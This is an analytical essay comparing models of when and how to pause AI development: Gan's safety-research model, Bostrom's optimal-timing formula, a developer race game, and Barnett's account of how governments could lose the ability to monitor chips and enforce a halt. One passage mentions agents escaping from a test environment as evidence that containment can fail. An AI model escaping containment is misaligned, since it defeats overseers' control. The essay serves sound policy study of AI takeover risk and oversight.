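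The developer should take a larger share of this computing power from customers early on. Knowledge gained early protects people from more of the later models, and customers lose less when the models are weak. This reason to act before customers depend on AI doesn't involve politics. But customers aren't always the best source of computing power. Gan cites one developer's accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of computing spending goes to things other than paying customers. At that level, customers lose less if the developer takes the computing power from capability research, even though this delays better models.

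### How far to trust the 8 per cent

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year of permitted delay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group also thought the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that arrangement as equivalent to a year's pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to reach 40 per cent. Nobody has measured this productivity, so the fitted value rests on a judgment about an untried arrangement.

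Gan also cites lower estimates. One forecasting group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Starting from a lower figure doesn't change the minimum productivities of 0.57 and 0.69, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. The assumed speed of development matters more for customers. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, they lose 43 per cent of five-year value under the policy.

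The ceiling is also surprisingly loose. It permits the three leading developers a combined chance of catastrophe of almost 5 per cent a month, and staying at the ceiling for 30 months would bring the total to 77 per cent. The policy does much better because the risk stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. A law that only copied the ceiling would therefore give a much weaker guarantee than a total of 8 per cent.

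A rule that slows development can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. Gan tests minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, which extend the 18 months to 30. If the safety work is useless, these minimums raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's analysis, slowing down prevents harm mainly by giving researchers time to learn something.

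### Is a later pause worth more?

Safety researchers may learn more from a strong model than from a weak one, and lessons from the weak one may not apply to the strong one. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in capability research, during which the developer uses the freed computing power for safety research. The table shows each fall in percentage points from a starting chance of 75 per cent.

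| Productivity on the final model, compared with the first | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best time to pause | Fall if the pause comes at the start | Fall at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | At the start | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | All | At the start | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same | Half | Month 2 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

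Waiting is noticeably better only in the last case, and its three-point gain there is easy to lose if the regulator's power shrinks in the meantime. If a pause at the start is certain to happen, waiting until month nine is better only if the regulator has at least a 94 per cent chance of still being able to impose the pause, because 94 per cent of 47.9 is about 45. Gan's model doesn't include this risk because it leaves out politics.

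A ceiling on monthly danger can also rule out the date that would otherwise be best. In the last case, no 12-month pause satisfies the scenario's ceiling, whenever it starts. If the ceiling is about three times as high, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, because a year of research before then doesn't protect people enough from the final models, and after then the developer has already broken the ceiling. A late pause can still make later models safer, but people have already been exposed to the excess danger.

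### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks the most valuable time to pause is after developers have built a superintelligent AI but before they release it widely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he counts only the interests of people alive today and compares them to a patient deciding when to have a risky operation for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a safe superintelligence could raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would accept a 97 per cent risk of death, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

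He then allows people to wait while the risk falls. The best delay in years, in his simplest version, is

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)].

Here p is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m and n are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk now is 50 per cent. According to the formula, if safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about nine years. If it halves the risk every year, the best delay is about four years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

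A more detailed version assumes that safety work progresses at a moderate pace until the system exists, then very fast for weeks or months once researchers can study it. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year and then slows down. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause starts when the system is ready and lasts a few months or years, and it can even be worth speeding up development beforehand.

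The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress. In Gan's last case, a milder version in which productivity rises threefold, the best pause moves only to the middle of the period. The two models also differ in that Bostrom's developer can study a finished system before deployment without triggering the catastrophe, whereas in Gan's model having the system is already dangerous. Bostrom's advice therefore suits a developer that can contain what it has built. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July are some evidence that containment can fail.

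Bostrom and Gan also disagree about the effect of growth in computing power during a pause. In Gan's model the growth is useful, because the developer can later repeat the old research with a small share of the computing power and spend the rest on safety. Bostrom worries that developers will use the accumulated computing power to advance explosively when the pause ends. Gan's plan avoids this only if somebody holds the developer to the original pace after the pause.

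### Can a pause be spent only once?

A country with a one-year lead over its rivals can't use that year early in development and again later. Gan's deadline works the same way. Public patience may be limited too. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. People who warn of a disaster that doesn't happen may also lose credibility.

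The voluntary pauses of summer 2026 suggest that developers can manage several short pauses, but they give little evidence about whether a government could order a year-long halt twice.

The value of a late pause is a reason to delay the pause, but little reason to delay the law that authorizes it. Researchers can study a finished model before release only if the developer lets them, and a regulator can hold the model back only if it already has the power. A legislature could grant that power now and let the regulator decide when to use it.

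Critics have objected more to Bostrom's starting point than to his calculations. He leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out, and including them would presumably justify much longer delays. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter expected people to quote it as vague support for acceleration. Someone, apparently Bostrom, replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's way of valuing outcomes all things considered, and was examining one part of a complicated ethical question.

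### When the prize is near and when it is distant

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) focuses on competition between developers, which Gan and Bostrom consider only as a limit on delay. In its model, developers race for a large prize, such as dominance in some field of AI, and earn smaller sums from their products on the way. At each step, a developer can skip precautions to move faster, but it then risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

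Suppose the prize is so near that other income hardly matters. Two careful developers split it and get 50 each. Skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much for the time spent, but it also creates a 60 per cent chance of a setback.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Developer skips them | 60 | 30 |

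Each developer gets more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and get 30 each instead of 50. A rule that requires both to take precautions therefore leaves both better off.

The rule is harmful if the risk of a setback is only 20 per cent. Two careless developers would then average 60 each, and the rule would cut this to 50. If the risk is 90 per cent, a careless developer competing with a careful one averages 15, so most developers in the model are careful without a rule. Regulation helps when the risk lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is a careless developer's speed divided by a careful one's. When s is 1.5, the range is 33 to 78 per cent. Adding competitors raises the upper limit, because at least one of them is then more likely to skip precautions and win.

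When the prize is distant, income from present products matters more. A developer caught skipping precautions loses some of that income, so most developers are careful. In some cases they are too careful for their own good, particularly when the risk of a setback is low and the chance of getting caught is moderate. In those cases, enforcing precautions reduces welfare, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking instead.

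The model's measure of welfare leaves out bystanders, who are most of the people a safety law is supposed to protect. In the basic version a setback hurts only the careless developer, and in an extension the developers share the damage. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, two careless developers gain 20 between them compared with two careful ones. If each setback also caused more than 50 in damage to bystanders, the expected damage would exceed that gain and the rule would be worth having. For catastrophes, regulation would help at far lower risks than the model suggests.

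The model also implies that growing revenue could make developers more careful. The more a developer earns from its present products, the more it has to lose if customers find out that it skipped a safety test. This holds as long as customers have a good alternative and would actually leave.

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, also warns against imposing strict rules too early. He suggests letting companies choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and punishing only those that sign and break it. This avoids requiring precautions where they aren't worthwhile. But the company most willing to take risks may decline to sign.

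### Which powers could governments lose first?

Gan's regulator can always tell how a developer uses its computing power and can always enforce the rules. Barnett examines how governments could lose those abilities. He considers a plan that bans training runs above a certain size, moves large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and lets countries check on one another. He lists 15 developments that could make the plan harder or impossible to carry out. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

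He recommends five steps that would keep the plan available without halting anything yet.

| What governments could lose | Barnett's rating | What he would do now |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where existing chips are | Difficult to reverse | Fit new chips with location checks, and rent small buyers remote access instead of selling them chips |
| A chip industry with few factories | Difficult to reverse | Restrict exports of chip-making equipment |
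| Reliable monitoring of what chips are doing | Reversible | Pay for research on telling training apart from serving customers |
| The chance to act before a dangerous model exists | Almost impossible to reverse | Require developers to report on capabilities and incidents |
| Other countries' consent to inspections | Reversible | Begin sharing information with China |

None of these steps limits how fast AI companies grow or how many people use their products. They also don't slow progress in algorithms, although he expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to need some limits on research. Leaving algorithmic progress unchecked is a serious weakness because, at the rates mentioned earlier, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today might take about 400 in five years, or fewer than 30 in two. Tracking large data centres gives us more time, but we don't know whether that means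 months or years.

Bostrom's list of ways that pauses can backfire suggests other objections. A system strong enough to enforce a worldwide limit could be used for political control, and a country might exempt its armed forces and move dangerous work there. Buyers abroad may also avoid American chips that report their location and build up a rival chip industry that nobody tracks. Barnett could answer that his five steps are much milder than a halt. But governments would still be building the system needed to enforce a halt, and the people who run it may want to use it.

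Barnett also admits that nobody can identify the point of no return before passing it, and concludes that governments should act early. But this argument applies equally well in any year, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on acting now. His case also matters less to a government that wants only published safety plans or legal liability, because he says such rules may not need comprehensive monitoring of training.

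If his ratings are roughly right, commercial dependence may not set the earliest deadline. A government could still break up an industry that had become too powerful, at considerable cost, but nobody has found a way to prove to a rival country that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

The technical deadline also affects how much commercial dependence matters. Before a dangerous model exists, Barnett's plan stops only the training of new models, so customers keep everything they already use. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, such as one that could automate AI research, officials would also have to control how people run it, even on small groups of chips. Customers might already rely on that model. A government that missed the technical deadline would therefore face a conflict with users that an earlier rule could have avoided.
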